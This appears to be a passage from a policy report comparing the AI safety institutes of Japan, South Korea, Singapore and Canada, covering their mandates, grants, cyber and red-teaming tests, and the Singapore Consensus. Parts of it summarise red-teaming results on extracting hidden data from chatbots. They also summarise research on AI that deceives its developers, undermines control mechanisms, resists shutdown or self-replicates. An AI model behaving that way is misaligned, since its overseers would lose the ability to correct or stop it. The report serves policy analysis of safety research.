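The government's AI headquarters settled on a draft of the second plan on 10 July. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi then promised to strengthen the institute and review the AI law so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Headquarters*, 2026). Most of her speech was about investment, robots and the adoption of AI across Japanese society. In October, at a new council on AI and digital reform, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara repeated the instruction to strengthen the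 institute (Prime Minister's Office, *AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council*, 2026).

That month the institute published two rounds of cyber tests, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes in *Chinese open model GLM-5.3 more than doubles its predecessor's exploit-writing ability* (2026). The first round compared GLM-5.2, which anyone can download from the Chinese company Z.ai, with two of Anthropic's Claude models. The institute concluded on 2 October that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread to downloadable models only to a limited extent. But Z.ai had already released a successor, GLM-5.3, and outsiders were reporting that it was much better at writing such code.

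The institute tested the new model on the same benchmark, which contains 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model submits attack code, and a scoring tool runs the code and gives it up to 16 points for how much control it gains. GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor. The testers found in the logs that the model had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings in the software that connected the model to the test and ran both Chinese models again.

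| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the most advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

The American institute got about 9.8 for GLM-5.3, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task. The Japanese testers pointed out that they had attacked the component on its own, without the browser's other defences, and that the model's training data might have included these flaws. They also warned that a low score can't prove a model lacks an ability, as their own first attempt had shown.

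This is frontier testing of a kind that the British and American institutes also do, but its purpose is still practical. The Japanese institute suggested that companies use such results, alongside existing data on vulnerabilities, to decide which flaws to fix first.

Japan may adopt binding rules on misuse. Under the present law the government can investigate and advise AI companies but can't give them orders, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI law review considers safety duties and penalty-backed orders for high-performance AI* (2026). On 18 November a Cabinet Office working group presented an outline of a revision to the law. It would require safety measures and reports to the government from providers of high-performance AI that someone could misuse for cyberattacks or CBRNE terrorism (CBRN plus explosives). The rules would cover foreign companies too, but penalties would apply only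 to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order, according to the newspaper's *Outline of AI law revision limits penalties to failures to report or obey orders* (2026).

### South Korea's launch

South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, inside the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). The government had committed to the institute that May at the AI Seoul Summit, which it hosted with Britain as the successor to the Bletchley summit. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) presents the opening as a follow-up to the Seoul summit.

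When the science ministry announced the launch, it named loss of control among the risks the institute would address. South Korean policy researchers already knew the idea. In a paper on the international spread of AI safety institutes, Yoo Jae-heung, Noh Jae-won and colleagues at the Software Policy and Research Institute had already cited experts who warn that AI could develop into a superintelligence, escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. That warning is very close to the safety camp's view, but the researchers put it after inaccurate output, deepfakes and cyberattacks, and attributed it to others.

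The institute's first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, stressed that it was not a regulator. In Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, Kim calls it a "collaborative institution" that would help South Korean AI companies reduce the risks that hold them back in world markets. On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies agreed to work with it as a consortium.

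The institute has kept both aims. On its website, in *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*, it says it evaluates the risks of AI models and researches ways to reduce them, and also helps South Korean companies compete and expand abroad. These aims are compatible as long as foreign customers want evidence of safety. They would conflict if the institute found a serious problem with a leading South Korean model. It might be slow to publicise the problem because its director promised to support industry.

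### A safety law for models that did not yet exist

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials considered it the first law anywhere to impose safety requirements on frontier AI. The act also provides a legal basis for the institute, which is to oversee safety and trust assessments.

The act regulates the labelling of AI-generated content, automated decisions in critical sectors such as energy and transport, and the safety of high-performance models. The safety duties apply to models that meet technical criteria, including a threshold for training computation, which the implementing decree sets at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models have to identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

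When the act came into force, the government believed that no existing model, South Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Legislators had thus taken the precaution the safety camp asks for, making rules for a danger before it arrived. This contrasts with the American institute's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. Because the act's threshold is based on computation, it applies whatever the danger turns out to be. Japan's outline, by comparison, starts from the possibility that someone will misuse a model.

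There are good reasons not to read too much into this. The science ministry described the act as designed primarily to help the domestic AI industry grow, and much of it concerns research funding, data, training and help for start-ups. The government will not investigate or fine companies for at least a year. After that, it can fine a company only for ignoring a corrective order, and the maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) is very small for a developer that can afford to train a model above the threshold.

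Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters that the rules reflected "the most basic level of global consensus" and that people should be able to use AI "with a sense of trust". The Japanese institute could have given the same explanation. The frontier clause reflects the safety camp's thinking more than any other part of South Korean policy, but the ministry that administers it justifies the law by appealing to trust and growth.

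### Weapons, fakes and American laboratories

The institute's research since 2025 shows its priorities more clearly. In October 2025 its director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said that institutes around the world were moving from theoretical threats posed by the underlying models to security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). Kim expected a much larger budget in 2026, to expand testing and deepen partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

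The institute was already moving in this direction in August 2025, when its researchers went to Livermore, California, for a workshop on AI and CBRN weapons that the US State Department supported. Korea AISI's *International cooperation on CBRN AI security risks in Livermore* (2025) lists hands-on red teaming and benchmarking among the subjects. The institute's *AI Safety Institute and US experts discuss AI security in the CBRN field* (2026) describes a four-day return meeting in Pangyo in January 2026. About 30 of the institute's people met 11 Americans from the State Department, two national laboratories and the American AI institute, then called CAISI. They focused mainly on biology and also visited South Korea's Agency for Defense Development.

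At that meeting the South Korean researchers presented work on testing AI agents in closed environments, generating CBRN test questions automatically, and detecting deepfakes and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The agent tests were part of a programme on weapons and misuse, though such tests could also be used to study loss of control.

The strongest sign of the institute's continued interest in control is its AI Risk Map, a project to identify and organise emerging risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has collaborated on it since July 2025. IST links the project to "growing concerns over diminishing human control of autonomous systems", though that phrase is IST's own, and the two organisations proposed to map the risks "through a national security lens". The project covers human control, but that is much weaker evidence of interest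 than a team or budget devoted to the subject would be.

The safety camp is active in Seoul. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches alignment, held a workshop there for nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations, as it reports in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). The workshop shows the camp's interest in South Korea, but it is weaker evidence that the South Korean institute is interested in the camp.

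### Deals with AI companies

Both institutes have signed agreements with the companies whose models they most need to test. The Japanese institute signed one with Anthropic on 29 October 2025 and another with OpenAI on 29 May 2026. It describes the Anthropic agreement as cooperation towards "a trusted AI ecosystem".

South Korea's agreement with OpenAI followed in June 2026, as IANS reported in *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). According to Digital Today, the institute and the company will share methods and benchmarks for testing high-risk fields and work on evaluations that account for the Korean language and South Korean society. The United States, Britain and Japan had already signed similar agreements.

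These deals are weak evidence about identity. Anthropic and OpenAI employ many people from the safety camp, but any government that wants to examine frontier models has to deal with their makers. The division of labour in South Korea is more informative. According to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*, the Korea Internet & Security Agency took charge of the country's participation in an OpenAI programme that gives selected organisations the company's latest models for cyber defence. In Japan, the AI Safety Institute itself publishes cyber evaluations. So South Korea's institute could look less interested in hacking than Japan's only because another agency does more of the work.

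### Where the two institutes differ

Researchers from the two institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. Akinai's account, based on the Japanese institute's notice, describes what each side chose to present to the 30 or so others in the room. The South Koreans spoke about policy research, the evaluation of AI models, and red teaming of models that handle images and sound as well as text. The Japanese spoke about healthcare, robotics, conformity assessment and data, and then about JAI-Trust. Both were strongly interested in testing models in languages other than English, which matters both to people worried about mistranslated prescriptions and to people worried about safeguards that fail in Korean. The institutes announced no joint project.

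Japanese and South Korean officials held their own talks in Seoul on 21 October. The agenda included frontier AI and the Hiroshima process, according to *Japan and South Korea hold second round of AI talks in Seoul* (Akinai, 2026).

The five tests bring out the same contrast:

| Test | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of safety | Fairness, privacy, security and transparency | Risks that include loss of control |
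| Mandate and host | Advice and standards for twelve ministries, from an IT agency | Legal role in safety assessments, inside a research institute |
| Main subjects of testing | Product quality and, since 2026, cyber misuse | CBRN misuse, safeguards, agents and deepfakes |
| Partners | Mostly Japanese companies and research bodies | South Korean consortium and US security agencies |
| Self-description | Hub for safe, secure and reliable AI | Research hub that also helps companies compete |

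South Korea's institute comes closer than Japan's to the safety camp in its definition of safety and its mandate. But the most important evidence shows that the two institutes are more alike than their founding documents suggest. Neither is known to have an equivalent of the British institute's teams and grants for research on loss of control and alignment. Both test for misuse and want to help national industry, so they resemble the American institute more than the British one.

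The two institutes reached this position from different starting points, and neither path required anyone to adopt the safety camp's view of the future. The South Korean institute started with a list of risks that included the camp's central fear, and its director later described a general move away from "theoretical" threats. The Japanese institute started with product quality and added misuse of frontier models when models became good enough at hacking to worry the government.

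## How does Singapore combine safety research with commercial testing?

Singapore's commercial aims for AI safety are at least as strong as Japan's and South Korea's. But its government has twice brought prominent members of the safety camp together to agree on research priorities, including how to control systems more capable than people. The Singapore AI Safety Institute does little of that research itself. Most of its published work is about chatbots and AI agents that leak data or behave worse in languages other than English.

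### A trust centre with a second title

Josephine Teo, then minister for communications and information, announced the Digital Trust Centre on 1 June 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), a press release from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes two kinds of "trust technologies". One kind lets people analyse data while keeping it private. The other helps verify and explain how an AI system performs. The centre was to fund research, turn ideas into products, give businesses a place to experiment with sharing data, and train 100 specialists.

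The centre already had a budget, a director and a commercial mission when IMDA made it Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024. It then took on international work on "gaps in global AI safety science" but kept its earlier aims. Its listed objectives still include helping industry to digitalise and building "a competitive edge" through new intellectual property.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute also presented older kinds of research as relevant to its new role. It published a list of projects with a column for that relevance. The list puts a project on verifiable computation under "Enhance LLM" and one on prejudice in AI under "Red-Teaming". Other projects deal with invented facts, toxic images and watermarks for AI-generated content. Researchers had recognized these problems without the safety camp's help and were working on them before the Bletchley summit.

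The institute defines AI safety as finding and addressing risks so that models "function as intended and meet specifications". Its definition goes further than Japan's by adding that failures in large companies' models could affect national security and public safety, but it doesn't mention loss of control.

IMDA, the lead agency, sets policy and represents Singapore abroad, while the centre does the technical work. The institute can't really be understood apart from IMDA, which describes itself as an economic developer, a regulator and a "social leveler".

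### Testing the product as well as the model

IMDA offered AI testing tools before it had a safety institute. In May 2022 it launched AI Verify, a framework and toolkit that companies can use to show that their AI meets principles of responsible use. Ten companies tried an early version. IMDA later set up a non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, which also offers Moonshot, an open-source tool for testing generative AI.

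In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the pilot. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Britain, the United States, France and Taiwan. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside tester had to test the whole application as well as the model inside it.

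Most of the applications were ordinary office tools. The accounting firm PwC tested a bank's internal question-answering bot, and another firm tested a tool that summarises medical reports. Advai, one of the British Taskforce's first partners, tested a service that checks suspected scams.

The deployers cared most about accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their use, and content safety. Their testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks. They usually wrote test data for each application, then had people or another language model judge the answers. The AI Verify Foundation concluded that human review alone will not scale and that testers need models as judges, though people have to calibrate them and simpler, cheaper methods are sometimes enough. Participants also wanted industry standards and an accreditation scheme for testing firms.

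Drawing on this, the AI Verify Foundation argues that most AI testing has dealt with the safety and alignment of models, and that "a shift is required" towards the reliability of the applications built on them. It accepts that work on model safety is necessary, but doesn't think it is enough to get AI into hospitals and banks. That is a fair point, since a sound model can still fail when a company connects it to the wrong database. But someone else would have to answer the safety camp's main question, because a bank can find out whether its chatbot gives correct answers but not whether the underlying model would deceive its developers.

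The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. It aims to reduce barriers to adoption, inform testing standards and support "a viable AI assurance market", according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. In one case, the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank submitted a chatbot meant to explain staff benefits. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that when testers asked it in Thai about the stock exchange, it named particular securities in a way that could pass for investment advice.

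IMDA has also drafted a voluntary starter kit for testing applications. When the AI Verify Foundation described it in *What's next?*, the kit covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to attack.

### Red teaming in Asian languages

IMDA's red-teaming challenges respond to a different worry, that companies build and test their safeguards mainly for English speakers in the West. The first, in November and December 2024, focused on cultural stereotypes. IMDA ran it with Humane Intelligence, Rumman Chowdhury's non-profit. Chowdhury had held an early role at the British institute. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) gives the results.

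In the main event, 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine countries, including China, India, Japan and South Korea. They tested four models, among them Anthropic's Claude and Singapore's own SEA-LION, in English and in a language of their region. The organisers told them to write as ordinary users would, not as attackers. Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses the experts flagged as biased, and 86% of the accepted responses took only one prompt. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were particularly effective at drawing out bias. Another 308 people took part online and produced 1,887 more accepted examples.

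Regional languages accounted for 69% of the successes in the main event. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but admits that the experts' own language skills influenced the result. Because the figure is a share of successes rather than a success rate, it doesn't measure how much weaker the safeguards are.

The second challenge, in January 2026, gave better evidence on this point. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract hidden information from seven simulated applications, built in English and then translated. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates per attempt for four types of attack. Attacks that exploited the way a system splits text into small units succeeded 53% of the time in regional languages and 22% in English. But attacks that relied on social or cultural cues succeeded more often in English (38%) than in regional languages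 (26%), and a third type worked about equally well in both. So the claim that AI is less safe outside English holds for only some types of attack. The regional figures are averages across countries, and practice on one version of a challenge may have helped participants with the other.

IMDA also found that the same prompt could cause a data leak on one attempt but not on the next. This inconsistency is a problem for anyone testing for risks, from leaked passwords to bioweapons.

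Between the two challenges IMDA moved from testing models to testing applications, and from bias to data security. Neither challenge dealt with catastrophic risk.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, while the assurance pilot was under way, Singapore hosted a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for technical safety research. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result. The eight-member planning committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT, who are among the best-known scientists warning of catastrophic risk, as well as Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two IMDA officials, Lee Wan Sie and Vanessa Wilfred, helped coordinate the writing.

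The committee drafted the Consensus, sent it to the participants and revised it over several rounds. No government signed it, and contributors took part as individuals. They included people from safety-camp organisations (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research) and from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Chinese laboratories. Staff of the British, Japanese, South Korean and French institutes also contributed, as did Lam Kwok Yan, who directs the Digital Trust Centre. Nobody from the American institute is on the list of contributors.

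Song and colleagues divide the research into three areas:

- risk assessment, which measures how severe and how likely a harm is;
- development, which covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify the result;
- control, which covers monitoring a system after it has been built and intervening when it misbehaves.

Any engineer would accept much of this, but the first area includes loss of control, and the third has a section on the "AGI and ASI control problem", which is how to control AI that matches (AGI) or far exceeds (ASI) people at cognitive work. That section covers systems that "may actively and strategically attempt to undermine control mechanisms".

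The proposals in that section come from the safety camp. For scalable oversight, researchers might have two powerful systems debate each other so that a weaker judge can spot the flaws in each side's case. Corrigibility research would look for ways to build a system that lets an authorised person change its goals or shut it down. This is hard because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being stopped. Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own, would estimate the probability that another system's next action breaks a safety rule and block the action if the risk was too high.

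The participants agreed to study these problems without agreeing that disaster was likely. Song and colleagues report that some experts find loss of control implausible while others expect it. The participants also left out policy, so the Consensus takes no position on whether companies should slow down. A government could host it without accepting the safety camp's more burdensome demands.

After a second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published an updated version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They added a fourth area, societal resilience, because prevention had not stopped a growing number of incidents. They warn that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years, and that some AI agents may soon behave like an "invasive species in cyberspace". The section on very capable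 systems no longer has "AGI" and "ASI" in its heading, or separate passages on corrigibility and containment. But the paper covers loss of control at greater length elsewhere, including experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown. Bengio and colleagues also want better checks on AI companies that use AI to supervise their own AI.

### One programme, or a host with a different day job?

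Singapore's officials have good grounds for treating all this as one programme. The same people run much of it. Lin Wanxuan and Erica Liaw of IMDA were in the secretariat for the 2026 Consensus, and both explained the second red-teaming challenge to GovInsider. The Consensus also overlaps partly with the commercial work. Bengio and colleagues call for safety benchmarks in many languages and for independent testing firms to turn research into repeatable tests and certification schemes. Even the alignment research fits the institute's definition of safety, since Song and colleagues say alignment in practice means "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

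Both sides of the programme also have the same justification. Both versions of the Consensus say in their introductions that trust will help people "embrace AI with confidence" and leave room for innovation, language that would fit in IMDA's promotional material. On this view, scientists identify the problems, testers turn the findings into products, and people adopt more AI because it is safer.

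On a sceptical view, Singapore provides the safety camp with a venue while its own institute does assurance. A small trading country that deals with both the United States and China gains from hosting meetings between their scientists, whatever its officials think about superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues stress that rivals have a mutual interest in safety research, as Boeing and Airbus do in aviation safety. A country needs only to want that cooperation in order to host it.

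The Singapore AI Safety Institute's publications from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the sceptics. The institute describes two main kinds of testing. One covers languages and cultures, including work with Japan's institute to translate safety benchmarks and with Canada's to check whether language models judge answers consistently across languages. The other covers AI agents. The institute also studies emotional dependence on AI and the habit of letting AI do one's thinking. It helped lead the international network's joint tests, beginning with the one reported in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). None of the work it describes is about deception, resistance to shutdown or weapons, which the Consensus lists as priorities.

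The institute lists both versions of the Consensus among its resources, but that takes little effort. It is more telling that, since the Consensus was published in May 2025, the institute has chosen to work on the problems closest to its older business. Nobody in the 2026 list of contributors is listed under the institute's name, but this is weak evidence because IMDA and Nanyang Technological University were both well represented.

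The programme is therefore coherent as IMDA policy, which aims to build trust and adoption, but the sceptical view more accurately describes what the institute researches. Singapore has done more than Japan or South Korea to get the safety camp's concerns discussed internationally, though its own institute spends little of its research time on them.

AI agents could change this. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes gave agents 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer service, to see whether they would leak sensitive data. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026), which also summarises this joint test, says that agents sometimes completed a task correctly but still mishandled the data. The agents were careless rather than disobedient, but testers looking for disobedience also have to check more than whether an agent finished the job.

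The 2026 Consensus came with a companion report on agents, which draws on the practices of AI developers. One of its ten principles is that people must be able to interrupt an agent. A bank needs this ability if an agent starts sending customers the wrong letters. It also matters to the safety camp, which has asked for years what happens if an agent resists being interrupted.

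## How close is Canada's institute to the safety research community?

The Canadian AI Safety Institute funds research on alignment and on models that deceive the people training them, which the Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes aren't known to do. Some of the Canadian money goes through a fund that the British institute leads, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the safety camp's best-known scientists, works in Montreal. But the institute has announced more money for work on misinformation, bias and AI's other social effects than for alignment, and it does much more grant-making than testing.

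### A research funder with two branches

François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, launched the institute on 12 November 2024 at Mila, the Montreal AI research institute that Bengio founded. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the safety institute started with 50 million Canadian dollars for five years. The American centre adopted the same abbreviation, CAISI, seven months later.

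A small office in the innovation ministry oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners, while two other bodies run the research. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, gives grants to scientists who propose their own projects. The National Research Council, a federal science agency, carries out projects the government chooses, either on priorities such as cybersecurity or jointly with institutes abroad. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, contrasted this arrangement with the British and American institutes, whose original purposes included testing models.

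CIFAR's share of the institute's original budget was $27 million, so a count of CIFAR's grants leaves out the other $23 million, nearly half of the total. CIFAR announces its grants one by one, but much less is public about the National Research Council's projects. The institute has worked with Singapore's institute on using language models as judges, and has published a paper on what evaluators should disclose.

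At the launch, the government gave disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as examples of AI risks. The same announcement quoted Bengio, who wanted "robust safety guarantees" for frontier models. Tech Policy Press questioned whether the institute would prioritize the most significant risks of next-generation systems.

In *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, Lowey (2025) reported from a webinar with co-directors Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot that CIFAR's programme would initially focus on current and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy and discrimination, and leave aside the possibility that a superhuman AI could threaten humanity's survival. The programme's aims were broader a year later, when Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, listed bias, disinformation, cyberattacks, unreliable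 models and malfunctions such as "the loss of human control and oversight".

### Where the grants went

CIFAR announced 24 projects in four rounds between June 2025 and March 2026. By subject, they divide roughly as follows:

| Main subject | Projects | Announced funding |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control of AI systems | 7 | $960,000 |
| Misuse and security | 2 | $200,000 |
| Reliability of AI in particular uses | 3 | $300,000 |
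| Present harms and social effects | 12 | More than $2.6 million |

Alignment gets just under a quarter of the money. CIFAR may extend its four newest alignment grants for a second year, which would raise that share to about a third. Some projects could go in a different row, but no reasonable sorting would make alignment the largest category.

*CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes the first ten projects, which received $100,000 each. Three are about alignment. Bengio's project trains a model to look for the hidden reasons behind a statement and estimate how likely each one is to be right. The eventual aim is a guardrail that monitors AI agents, similar to the "Scientist AI" he has proposed elsewhere. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University is using debates between AI agents to improve their reasoning about social norms,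 on the view that people disagree about values and have built institutions to settle those disagreements. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto wants to turn documents such as training manuals into formal rules that an agent can use and people can read.

Two more grants concern security. Gauthier Gidel of Mila is automating the search for weaknesses in language models. Ebrahim Bagheri, Jian Tang and Benjamin Fung are protecting knowledge graphs from people who plant false information in them. These graphs are databases of linked facts that some search tools and chatbots use. CIFAR groups this second project with misinformation. None of the 24 grants funds tests of whether AI helps people build weapons or break into computers. Such testing is the only programme that the British and American institutes still share.

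The three projects on reliability are mostly engineering. Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing safeguards for chemistry laboratories that run themselves, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Foutse Khomh, Lei Ma and Randy Goebel are developing tests for models that control robots, write software or drive cars. Jackie Chi Kit Cheung and Jin Guo's project, "Maintaining meaningful control", is about giving programmers a better interface to AI coding tools and has little to do with AI escaping human control.

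The largest grants deal with present harms. In November 2025 CIFAR gave two teams $700,000 each over two years, as Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*. One team, led by Bagheri and Maura Grossman, is building a free tool to help courts spot fake evidence. The other, led by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and Blessing Ogbuokiri, studies Nigerian Pidgin English, which language models often misclassify as offensive. Together these two grants are worth more than the funding for all the alignment projects. Two of the first ten projects also address present harms: Matthew Taylor and Brian McQuinn's tool for detecting foreign influence campaigns, and Mijung Park's work to stop image generators from producing sexual content or reproducing private data.

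For the final round, CIFAR invited proposals led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes the eight winners. Jean-François Godbout's team will test whether AI can correct false beliefs in English and French. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik will study whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change people's politics, and Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson will test safeguards against biased AI in public consultations. Victoria Lemieux's team is designing a way for Indigenous communities to oversee AI. Matt Ratto and Zhijing Jin want models to understand social norms, and Jesse Perla and colleagues are working out how to certify AI for professional roles.

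The other two winners use the safety camp's vocabulary for different purposes. Clemens Possnig, Elliot Creager and Rohit Lamba are working on "democratic alignment", which would let communities steer a model according to how strongly they hold their preferences. One technique is quadratic voting, in which each person has a budget of credits and casting *n* votes on an issue uses *n*² credits. Michael Inzlicht is studying "deceptive alignment" in medical chatbots, meaning false empathy that makes patients trust a machine too much. In the safety camp, the term usually means that a model behaves well in training to hide a goal of its own. Counting such terms in grant titles would therefore overstate Canada's closeness to the camp.

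### Joint grants with Britain

The clearest institutional link to the safety camp is the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund. In February 2026 CIFAR added four Canadian projects to it, each with computing power and $165,000 for the first year. Brooks (2026) describes the projects' aims in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.

Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta assumes that models may become misaligned after release, for instance by gaming their objectives or through deceptive alignment in the safety camp's sense. Kong wants to find out whether further training can reliably correct such models or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards. If further training proves unreliable, that would matter a great deal, because developers depend heavily on it to correct models.

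Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, is studying failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. A model that fails once in a million uses would pass a test of a thousand questions about 99.9% of the time. Jiang plans to estimate such small probabilities with statistical methods that other fields use for rare events. Zhijing Jin is using game theory to look for mathematical guarantees about how groups of AI agents behave. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist, will generate simulated particle data whose underlying structure is known, so that researchers can check whether a model has learned it. Kahn's project is basic research on how AI learns and is only indirectly about alignment.

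These grants are better evidence of the institute's priorities than anything Bengio does, because CIFAR committed public money to an alignment fund. The sums are small, though, and the British institute set up and runs the fund.

### Bengio, Mila and the institute

Bengio doesn't run the institute's research programme, though he spoke up for the institute at its launch and CIFAR used the international scientific report he chairs as its first guide to research priorities. His grant was the same size as the other nine in its round. Régis is a specialist in health law at the Université de Montréal, and Papernot is a computer scientist in Toronto. The other nine members of their research council work mainly at universities, the National Research Council, or the national AI institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. Canada's academic AI establishment, which includes some people from the safety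 camp, runs the programme.

Montreal's research community is similarly mixed. Researchers from Mila took part in five of the first ten projects, but of those five, only Bengio's was on alignment. Mila also wants to create companies. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Mila is working with the investment firm Inovia Capital on a US$100 million fund for start-ups from the national AI institutes. People from the safety camp don't always work on its main concerns, either. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI, the American non-profit that held the alignment workshop in Seoul, belongs to Godbout's misinformation team.

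### The turn towards adoption

The government that founded the institute was also trying to pass an AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament. Evan Solomon became AI minister under Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney. Solomon thought the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation, according to *AI for All, Details to Follow* (Geist, 2026). The new national strategy, published in June 2026, includes no AI-specific regulation and relies on privacy and online safety laws instead.

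Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. It calls trust "the north star", because people will not use what they do not trust. The strategy notes that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It treats this as part of the low trust that holds back adoption, whereas the safety camp would first ask whether those Canadians are right.

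Yet the institute benefited from the strategy. The government promised it $50 million to expand its capabilities, as much as its original five-year budget, so that it could track emerging risks, do technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". The national AI institutes got $130 million to commercialise research. The government also plans a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products and will renew funding for AI standards, but it lists these separately from the safety institute. If they stay separate, Canada will divide the work much as Britain does, with other offices handling product assurance.

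Bengio appears in the strategy too. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is developing AI to oversee the agents companies deploy. The government presents LawZero, alongside Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, as evidence that Canada is at the frontier of AI. It hopes that safe-by-design models, if scaled commercially, could become "world-leading solutions to AI safety". The government is therefore supporting a safety-camp project, but partly for commercial reasons.

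The emphasis on adoption predates Solomon. In February 2025 Papernot called safety "a prerequisite to being able to adopt AI", and Régis said that nobody would adopt AI they thought was unsafe. The change of government mostly affected plans for regulation and left the institute and its usual justification in place.

### The partnership of October 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Canadian ministers began to speak more directly about control. Solomon convened like-minded ministers on 18 September to discuss AI safety, and three days later Carney signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* that Solomon had also discussed an international safety body with other G7 ministers. Canada signed the Paris Declaration in November. As with Bletchley, signing such statements requires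 little of a government.

The agreement with Britain of 13 October has more practical content. The two countries first announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, six months before Canada had an institute. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers three areas:

- **Standards:** the countries will develop compatible standards for AI security.
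- **Information:** they will share more of it, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports.
- **Technical work:** the institutes will regularly discuss frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods.

The governments also say they will be "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but they don't commit to either. The agreement names frontier risks but doesn't specify alignment or loss of control, and a partnership that dealt only with cyberattacks could satisfy most of it. It describes Canada as contributing research and Britain as contributing testing and evaluation.

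### Is Canada the closest match to Britain?

Of the four institutes outside Europe and the United States, Canada's most closely resembles the British one, chiefly because of its funding and partners. Canada's and South Korea's institutes both named loss of control as a risk, but Canada's has also given grants for alignment research. CIFAR defines the programme's scope as "both short- and long-term risks of frontier AI systems", which is broad enough to include the safety camp's concerns but doesn't give them priority.

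The match is weaker on the other criteria. The Canadian institute's mandate is to fund research and inform policy from inside an innovation ministry, while the British institute is now in the Cabinet Office. Canadian officials usually describe their institute's purpose as building trust. The two institutes differ most on testing. Japan's institute is closer to Britain's there, since it has published its own tests of whether frontier models can write attack code.

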